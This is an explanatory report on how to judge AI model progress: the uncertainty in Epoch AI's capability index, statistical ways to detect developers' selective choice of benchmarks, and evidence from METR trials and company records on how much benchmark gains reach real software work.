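Claude Opus 4.8 has a value of 157.7, and its successor, Claude Opus 5, has 161.6. At the normal rate of 14 points a year, this gain of 3.9 points equals 3.3 months of progress. Anthropic released the two models about two months apart, so the Opus line improved faster than the trend.

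The 90% interval is about ±2.1 points for Opus 4.8 and ±2.9 points for Opus 5. If the errors are independent, the interval for the gain is ±√(2.1² + 2.9²), or ±3.6 points, which is about 3 months either way. The gain could then be anywhere from a week or two to more than six months. That range is probably too wide, since many of the same benchmarks determine both values and some of their errors should cancel.

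The evaluator also has to choose what to compare the new model with. Opus 5 was a clear improvement for users of Opus 4.8, but Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 on the index six weeks earlier, so Opus 5 didn't raise the top score.

Both values must come from the same edition. In the earlier edition, the gain from o3 to GPT-5, both at their high settings, was 5.4 points, or 4.6 months of progress at today's rate. In the September 2026 edition, it is 2.9 points, or 2.5 months. OpenAI released the models 3.7 months apart, so the revision changes the gain from faster than today's rate to slower.

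The estimate also depends on the assumed rate of progress. At the pre-April 2024 pace, the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would count as almost six months of progress.

### Does one number hide uneven abilities?

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which equal 1 when two benchmarks rank models in exactly the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks rank two models in the same order about 80% of the time at a correlation of 0.79, and about 75% of the time at 0.68.

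The agreement is likely to be weaker for models released close together. Epoch AI points out that models from different years rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined the effect of release dates using Artificial Analysis's data on 96 model configurations, each with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities behind scores that rise and fall together, found one dominant factor that accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share. This fell to 59.6% after Zhu removed the part of each score that the release date could predict, but the sample was too small to rule out that the drop was due to chance.

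Zhu then tested how much information is lost by using a single number. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require several steps and tools. The average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation in these four, while a description with three factors explained 81%. That advantage disappeared when Zhu replaced linear prediction methods with decision trees, so a second or third number adds little on average. But release timing and model size alone explained 46%. The index therefore succeeds partly because newer models are better at nearly everything, which doesn't help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month.

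Two models with the same overall value can score very differently on a single benchmark. In Epoch AI's earlier edition, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning both had a value of 138.07. On OTIS Mock AIME, a test of competition mathematics, Grok 3 scored 56% and Claude 36%. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests how well models recognise places in pictures. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

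Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. These indices need only two benchmarks in the field, so they can be noisy.

Separate indices don't reveal uneven performance within a field. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains why users may run into a model's weaknesses more often than an average suggests. He compares the model's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons stand alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average gap is 5 metres, but 80% of the crossing is over the long gaps, so the gap beneath a person crossing averages 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons halves every gap, but 80% of the crossing is still over the longer ones. By analogy,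 a model can improve everywhere and still fail in surprising places. The paper is theoretical and contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how uneven any real system is.

### Does the choice of curve create the trend?

The index also depends on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that this assumption, not the data, determines the size of each gain. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as 1 unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as 2 units only because the logistic curve has that shape.

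Ho and colleagues' own tests support the objection. A straight line that stops at 0 and 100% fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. On a straight line, a rise from 90% to 95% counts as the same gain as a rise from 50% to 55%. The claim that the gain near the top is nearly four times as large is therefore an assumption that these data can't confirm.

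The long-run trend is less sensitive to the choice of curve. A model near the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle of a harder one, where the two curves differ less. Lewis accepts that another reasonable curve would change little beyond the small gaps between neighbouring models. He notes that the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. This is reassuring about the order, but it also means the sizes of the gaps add little to the ranking.

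Lewis considers it a more serious problem that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If progress slowed while new benchmarks covered a narrower range of difficulty, scores on them would still rise quickly. The equation can distinguish this from rapid progress only by assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, and there is no strong reason why chess puzzles and software tasks should. He suggests that the acceleration of 2024, which appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizons, could be an artefact that the two measures share.

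The evidence for that acceleration is moderate. In the paper's data, progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just below the factor of 2 that Ho and colleagues required for a detection. When they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. Reasoning models are a plausible cause, but the first ones came out five months after the estimated turning point. METR's time horizons have since become one of the index's 59 benchmarks, so agreement between the two is now weaker evidence than it was when Ho and colleagues compared them.

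Whether progress looks steady or explosive also depends on the scale. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so models that form a straight line on the index would form an exponential curve in hours. An evaluator can say that a model is ahead of the trend on a stated scale, but can't use the index to show that AI has become "twice as capable".

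Some comparisons depend only on the order of the models, so stretching the scale doesn't affect them. Kimi K3, an open model released on 16 July 2026, has an index value of 157.3. The first model with a higher value was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind the frontier. A different choice of curve would change this gap only if it changed the ranking. Training aimed at benchmarks could still distort it. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open models do more of this, and if they do, the true gap is larger. The method also can't measure a new leader's gain, because no earlier model has reached its level.

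### Benchmarks that are still too hard

The equation works best when models score near the middle of a benchmark's range. On a new benchmark where every model scores close to zero, very different values of difficulty and slope fit the data almost equally well.

Suppose that GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, scores 2% on such a benchmark. The logit of 2% is −3.89, so the difficulty is 2.65 + 3.89/α, where α is the slope. With a slope of 4, the difficulty is 3.62, and the best models, improving by 0.55 units a year, would need 21 months to reach 50%. With a slope of 8, the difficulty is 3.14, and they would need 11 months. The evaluator can't determine the slope from one score, and a single lucky answer can shift the estimate further. On a test with 100 questions, solving two instead of one changes the logit by 0.7.

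Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are probably too high, for the same reason. If so, an evaluator who relies on these estimates will underestimate how fast models will improve on those benchmarks. Once models start solving the tasks, Epoch AI can estimate the difficulty properly, and the values of models already on the index may shift again.

Index scores for the newest models are also uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to separate these models and testers have had little time to run those benchmarks. The 90% interval for o1 is now 2.8 points wide, while Claude Fable 5's is 6.4 points wide, or about five and a half months of progress. A new model can enter the index with only four scores, so an evaluator who converts its gain into months the week it is announced should repeat the calculation when more results are in.

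## Detecting selective choice of benchmarks

An announcement can mislead even when every score in it is accurate, because the developer chooses which benchmarks to include. Two models with the same value on Epoch AI's index can differ by 20 points on a single test, so either one can look better with the right selection. Independent runs of only the published benchmarks don't reveal this selection, because they will roughly reproduce the published gains.

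### The best six of twenty

Suppose that a developer runs a new model and its predecessor on twenty benchmarks, and that the true gains in percentage points are

10, 8, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2, −3, −4, −7

The average gain is 2 points. If the developer publishes only the first six, the average is 41/6, or 6.8 points.

The size of the overstatement depends on how much the gains vary and how many the developer leaves out. The standard deviation in this list is about 4.2 points. For normally distributed gains with that spread, the expected overstatement is:

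| Benchmarks published, out of 20 | Lead over the average, in standard deviations | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 1.87 | 7.9 |
| Best 3 | 1.47 | 6.2 |
| Best 6 | 1.11 | 4.7 |
| Best 10 | 0.77 | 3.2 |
| Best 15 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| All 20 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out just the five worst results nearly doubles the apparent gain, from 2 points to 3.7.

Chance error inflates the selected results further, an effect known as the winner's curse. If each measured gain has a standard error of 3 points, the measured gains have a standard deviation of √(4.2² + 3²), or 5.2, and the best six average about 7.8 points. Rerunning the same six would remove the luck and give an average of about 5.8. The other 3.8 points of overstatement remain because the real gains on those six benchmarks are larger than is typical, which can only be detected with the fourteen missing results.

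An evaluator who knows that the developer ran twenty benchmarks can partly correct for the selection. In the example without chance error, no hidden gain can exceed the smallest published one, which is 5 points, so the average over all twenty is at most (41 + 14 × 5)/20, or about 5.6 points. Assuming the gains are normally distributed gives a sharper estimate. The best six of twenty should average 1.11 standard deviations above the mean, and the sixth should be 0.59 above it. The published average of 6.8 points is 1.8 above the smallest published gain, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 and a mean gain of 2.9, much closer to the true gain of 2 points than the published average is.

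This correction assumes that the developer chose benchmarks purely by their results. If the developer chose the six because they resemble its customers' work, the correction would remove almost 4 points of gain that those customers will get. Developers also drop benchmarks for being faulty or saturated.

Developers can also choose a different model for each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model achieved all the published scores.

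### Which benchmarks developers highlight

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark named in the main announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 by eleven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The announcements of 112 releases named at least one benchmark, with 231 different benchmarks in total.

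Of these 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared with only one model. The published percentages imply that only about 17 benchmarks were each used by six or more of the eleven developers. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was the most common and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common, a translated version of MMLU, appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

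This makes it hard to compare developers. If each chose its benchmarks independently, two announcements would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time. They would share the tenth benchmark about 6% of the time and the fifteenth less than 3%. Developers of similar models probably share benchmarks more often than this.

Developers may label the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding benchmark. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who compares two developers' "reasoning" results may therefore be comparing different skills. Developers also tested their own models on benchmarks they had fully or partly created. Baack and colleagues counted 36 of these, including 10 from OpenAI.

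Some of the fragmentation has innocent causes. The sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, and developers have little reason to test these on the same benchmarks as a coding model. Also, 28.1% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, too late to be used in the earlier announcements. The study also excludes model cards, the longer technical documents where developers often publish further results. It has no data on results that developers withheld, so it can't show how often they chose which benchmarks to report based on the results.

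Evaluators can limit a developer's choice of benchmarks by using only those that several developers report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selects the benchmarks it audits this way. It pools the tables from five release reports, for models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, and keeps the benchmarks that at least two of the reports cite. This excludes benchmarks that only one report cites, but it favours those that developers have the most reason to train for.

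### Do models do better on the benchmarks that developers report?

Ho and colleagues used their capability scale to look for this kind of gaming. If developers train for the benchmarks they report, or report the ones that flatter their models, a model's capability should look higher on reported benchmarks than on unreported ones. The test has five steps:

1. Label a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight developers has published its own model's score on it at least once.
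2. Keep only benchmarks created in 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tend to be newer and harder. This leaves nine reported benchmarks, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. Add the ten unreported ones that have scores for the most models.
3. Estimate each model's capability twice, once from each group. The two estimates need a common scale, so one benchmark, the anchor, goes into both groups.
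4. Average the difference between the two estimates over all models. Repeat this with each benchmark as the anchor and average the results.
5. For each anchor, split the remaining benchmarks at random into two equal groups 100 times, and see how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one.

Capability came out 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor, with an average of 0.22, so Ho and colleagues concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence of gaming. (The paper gives the number of anchors as 19 in one place and 20 in another.)

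At the paper's main rate of progress, 0.55 units a year, the difference of 0.12 units equals about 0.22 years, or 2.6 months. The paper gives a sixth of a year, or 2 months. That figure may come from the paper's faster rate for the period after April 2024, 0.689 units a year, which would give about 2 months. The difference is small compared with a year of progress but large compared with the gains from some releases. For example, GPT-5 is only 0.14 units above o3 on the same scale.

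The test could easily miss a real effect of this size. With only 19 benchmarks, random splits often produce a gap of 0.12 units. If the random differences are roughly normal, a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. The result is then compatible with no inflation, but also with inflation of 0.3 or even 0.4 units, which is more than half a year of progress. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were about that large. The twenty or so p-values don't help much, because they all come from the same scores. The result does make inflation worth a whole year of progress unlikely.

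More benchmarks would narrow that range, but the design would still have two limitations. First, it labels each benchmark as reported or not, without tracking which developer reported which score. If OpenAI publishes a good result on a test and a rival hides a bad one, both models' scores count as "reported", so the design misses the rival's omission, which is the selective choice that matters here. Second, the equation can't detect a boost that all models share. If training for the reported benchmarks raised every model's scores equally, the equation would treat those benchmarks as easier, though the boost would cancel out of the gain from one model to the next.

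An evaluator can check a single release for selective choice of benchmarks by comparing the developer's reported results with those from a suite that an outside tester runs on every model. This helps because the tester chose the suite before seeing the new model's results. Artificial Analysis's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, support OpenAI's claim of a general improvement but show no gain in coding.

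### Funnel plots and selection models

Researchers in medicine and economics have long checked meta-analyses, which combine many studies statistically, for signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. According to *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024), the most common tool is the funnel plot, which plots each study's effect size against its standard error. Precise studies cluster around the average and imprecise ones scatter on both sides, forming a funnel. If researchers publish only significant results, small studies appear only if they find large effects, which leaves one corner of the funnel empty.

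Egger's test turns this into a regression:

effect = a + b × standard error + random error

Without selection, b should be zero. A positive b means that less precise studies report larger effects. A related method, trim-and-fill, estimates how many studies are missing from the empty corner and fills it with mirror images of studies from the other side.

A selection model estimates the chance of publication directly. Let f(y) be the distribution of all the gains that developers measured, and w(y) the probability that they publish a gain of y. The published gains then have the distribution

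w(y) f(y)/∫ w(t) f(t) dt

For example, suppose all measured gains are normally distributed with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 5. About 34% of them should be below zero. If only 10% of the published ones are, developers are about a fifth as likely to publish a loss as a gain, since (10/90)/(34/66) ≈ 0.2. In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the mean or the standard deviation and has to estimate them from the same data as w, which takes many results.

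Funnel plots and Egger's test can miss a lot of selective publication. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) describes a simulation in which each non-significant or negative study had only a 50% chance of publication. Of 300 studies, 118 were not published, yet the funnel plot looked roughly symmetrical and Egger's test gave a p-value of 0.21.

These methods have been used in AI research, but apparently not on developers' benchmark claims. The nearest application is *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of experiments in which people work with AI. In its run of 26 October 2026, Egger's test found no significant asymmetry among results on whether people and AI together outperform either alone (p = 0.098). Among results on whether people do better with AI than unaided, smaller experiments reported larger effects (p < 0.001), but trim-and-fill found no missing experiments. Small experiments may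 differ from large ones in ways unrelated to publication, so the asymmetry alone doesn't prove selection.

Benchmark announcements would be harder to analyse. The evaluator needs a gain and a standard error for each result, on a common scale, and enough results to see a pattern. The evaluator can approximate the standard errors from the number of questions and put the gains on the logistic scale. But a benchmark's size is related to its difficulty. MMLU is large and saturated, so today's models make small gains on it with small standard errors. Newer, harder tests often have a few hundred questions or fewer and leave room for large gains. Egger's test would therefore show asymmetry even if every developer published every result.

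When effect sizes are missing, researchers use cruder checks. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of AI methods that save computation by using only part of a system at a time, records only the direction of each result, so the reviewers compared how often preprints reported an improvement with how often papers in named journals or conferences did. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) tests for selective reporting of computing costs in 1,122 results. Papers in which AI won were about as likely to give a cost as papers in which it did not (p = 0.814). But authors are more likely to hide a cost because it is high than because the model was inaccurate, which this test would not detect.

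In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve equations for fluids. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. The count can't distinguish unpublished failures from failures that authors left out of the abstract.

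Selection is easiest to detect when someone can reconstruct the results that a developer might have published. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) did this for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, by running them with many prompts. Most developers' published scores were above the median of the resulting range. This doesn't prove intent to mislead, since a developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

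### Reporting standards

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities that someone could misuse. The standard has 28 criteria, such as stating the exact model version, the number of questions, the number of runs and the uncertainty. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Developers may withhold dangerous details if an independent body confirms that it has seen them.

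Some of STREAM's criteria make selective interpretation harder. For full credit, a developer must state which scores would indicate a dangerous capability and whether it set those thresholds before running the test. But the checklist doesn't require a list of every evaluation the developer ran, so a report could fully describe five benchmarks and omit a sixth.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard, which all three had helped to write, to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria and gave each the best rating that any evaluation in the three reports had earned. On that generous measure, the reports fully met 8 criteria and partly met another 8. No report met the remaining 7, which included fully describing how the developer prompted the model and stating the conditions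 that would prove the report's conclusions wrong.

Individual evaluations did worse. The best one in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best one in the Claude report met 11 of 23. For o3, one evaluation met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22. The developers published these reports before the standard existed, so the scores are a baseline, not a measure of compliance. They are probably better than the industry average, because Reed and colleagues picked companies that were already relatively open.

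The choice of test can also hide a real gain. In safety reports, a low score can suit the developer better than a high one. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. Both scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better. SecureBio, which created the test, later used its recommended version, in which a model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's report predates that recommendation, so the choice was not necessarily deliberate, but a reader of the report would have missed the 9-point gain.

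There is little evidence on later practice. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed more than ten chemical and biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek R1. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. This finding suggests that companies' commitments have improved, but it doesn't measure how completely they report benchmark results.

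### Committing before the results are in

Some psychology journals accept a study based on its plan and publish it whatever the outcome, a format known as Registered Reports. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may use the format for riskier ideas, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 52-point gap.

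An AI developer could similarly name its benchmarks, harness and comparison models before testing, then publish every result. But the developer can first run the benchmarks privately and commit only to those on which its model did well. A psychologist who has to recruit hundreds of volunteers would find this harder.

Secret questions would close this loophole. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a system modelled on supervised exams, and presents a prototype. Testers keep the questions hidden until the exam and run every model in the same sealed environment. Before releasing the questions and answers, they publish a hash, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. Each model receives a score for each field as well as an overall score, so a developer can't show only the fields where its model does well. The system still depends on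 developers agreeing to take the exam and on testers keeping the questions secret.

An easier remedy would be for developers to list every benchmark they ran on the released model, with either the score or the reason for leaving it out. Even the number of benchmarks alone would help, because the correction in the example of twenty benchmarks depends on it.

Without such a list, an evaluator can compare an announcement with the same developer's previous one and see which benchmarks are missing. If the older model already scored 97% on one of them, saturation probably explains the omission. If it scored 45%, the evaluator should look for an independent score on that benchmark before accepting the developer's average.

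## Estimating how much of the gain reaches real work

A complete list of accurate scores would still leave open how much a new model changes people's work. A benchmark task usually comes with clear instructions, and a program grades the result. At work, someone has to decide what to build, check it and persuade other people to accept it. If AI speeds up only part of a job, the other parts limit the gain. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, describes the limit:

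overall speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code. The old model made this part five times as fast as working by hand, and the new one makes it ten times as fast. The programmer's overall speed rises from 1.32 to 1.37 times the speed without AI, a gain of only 4%.

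The formula assumes that people keep doing the same tasks. If a model becomes cheap or good enough for jobs that nobody gave it before, the effect can be much larger than you would expect from the scores. Suppose that a job has 20 steps, errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Raising the model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 99% then raises the share of jobs it finishes from 36% to 82%.

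### Would maintainers accept the code?

A bug fix can pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, even when the tests have no faults, and still be something the project would reject. In March, METR (2026) published a study of how often this happens. Four maintainers (the developers who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by five AI models. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

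Of the 296 fixes, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR counted fixes that failed the tests as rejected, and used these 31 to check that assumption. They covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid fix in only one of those tasks.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years earlier. They didn't know who or what had written each fix, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose fixes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would turn down roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The adjusted rates averaged 24.2 points below the benchmark scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

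METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68% itself. That figure is based on 47 fixes, so it has a standard error of 6.8 points and a 95% interval from about 55% to 81%. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% has an adjusted rate of 50%, but the true adjusted rate could be from 42% to 62%.

When METR counted every fix that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, a threshold that about 85% of the human fixes met, the models' scores were still about half their test scores, so disagreement over finishing touches doesn't explain the gap.

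If maintainers accept the same share of passing fixes from two models, the proportional gain from one to the other stays the same, however low that share is. For example, if they accept half, a rise in score from 40% to 60% becomes a rise from 20% to 30%. The gain in points is halved, but the newer model still produces 50% more usable fixes. The proportional gain is overstated only if maintainers accept a smaller share of the newer model's passing fixes.

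METR found weak evidence that the acceptance rate rose more slowly than the benchmark score, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). But a difference of about this size would appear even if maintainers accepted a constant share of passing fixes. The number of passing fixes rose from 30 of 95 for the oldest model to 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the benchmark score rose by about 28 points a year and averaged 56%. The acceptance rate was 24 points lower on average, so maintainers would accept about 57% of passing fixes. If that share had stayed the same, the acceptance rate would have risen about 12 points a year more slowly than the score. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that the share rose or fell with newer models.

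METR also cautions that it did not measure the limit of what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer would revise the fix after review. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The study includes no model from 2026.

### What experts and developers expected

People who know the work well can misjudge AI's effect on it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a randomized trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

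Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

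A task that would take the developers 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. Before the trial they had predicted 76 minutes, and afterwards they believed it had taken 80. Their experience during the trial reduced their error by only 4 minutes, from 43 to 39.

The developers could tell a long task from a short one but misjudged the difference AI made. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

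METR later wrote that the slowdown surprised it partly because the best models could already solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. The merge study makes the slowdown a little less surprising, since many of those solutions would have needed more work. Becker and colleagues found that developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The developers also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add. These conditions don't apply to most programming, and the trial doesn't show that AI slowed other developers in early 2025.

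### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

Neither result alone shows that AI saved time. But if the two trials' errors are independent, the returning developers' result differs from the 2025 result by 2.3 standard errors on a logarithmic scale, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole change.

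METR considers its new estimates unreliable, mainly because the people who gain most from AI did not take part. Some developers refused because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it.

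Suppose AI halves the time for 30% of a developer's work and cuts it by 10% for the other 70%. If the developer submits only the other 70% to the trial, it measures a saving of 10%, while the true saving is 22%. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably a lower bound. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI. The bias in which tasks developers submit will get worse as the tools improve, so trials are likely to underrate the newest models the most.

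Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's estimates, which were wrong by about 40 percentage points in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

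The speedup and the gain in value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour that would take ten hours by hand. That is a tenfold speedup, but if the display wasn't worth ten hours of work, the gain in value is much smaller.

METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

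### More code, fewer releases

Company records show what people produced without relying on their impressions. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of these developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

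Part of that rise could have other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate was that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave smaller average increases of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 95% level, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

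The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The increase was 44% in projects started since 2022 but 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. This fits METR's finding that AI helped little in large, mature projects.

Reviewers did not keep up as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this measure can miss defects that take longer to surface.

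This company may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those without traces of AI, and the median gap between that rate and the rate for AI-assisted ones was 8.1 points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap.

Such records are little help in measuring the effect of one new model. He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of three Claude releases, but a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have just as large an effect. People were learning to use AI and using it more throughout the period, and the data can't separate this from improvements in the models.

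Merged code still needs more work before it becomes software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

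| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases slightly exaggerates how much of the gain is lost, because only the commit figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate releases for these agents because they cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still almost five times the percentage rise in releases.

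Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks in human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage, which means that one can replace the other only to a small extent. If both inputs count equally and both start at 1, this elasticity gives

output = (½ × AI^(−3) + ½ × human^(−3))^(−1/3)

Output rises by 21% if AI's contribution doubles while human effort stays the same, and by only 26% if AI's contribution grows without limit. Halving the time people need for review would therefore help more than another large gain in writing code.

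In these results, autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 30%. The better tools helped, but by far less than the increase in code suggests.

In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people need more time to find them. Their data also leave out most software that companies build for themselves, where more of the value could lie.

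### How much does the share of AI-written code reveal?

AI developers often cite their own use of AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This share could mean that Anthropic produced at least five times as much code as before, if people kept writing as much as they had. It could also mean that the company gained nothing, if Claude only wrote what people would otherwise have written in the same time.

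Anthropic and METR both estimated that Anthropic's pace of research had not quite doubled. That is a large gain for a whole company, but it can't be inferred from the 80% figure.

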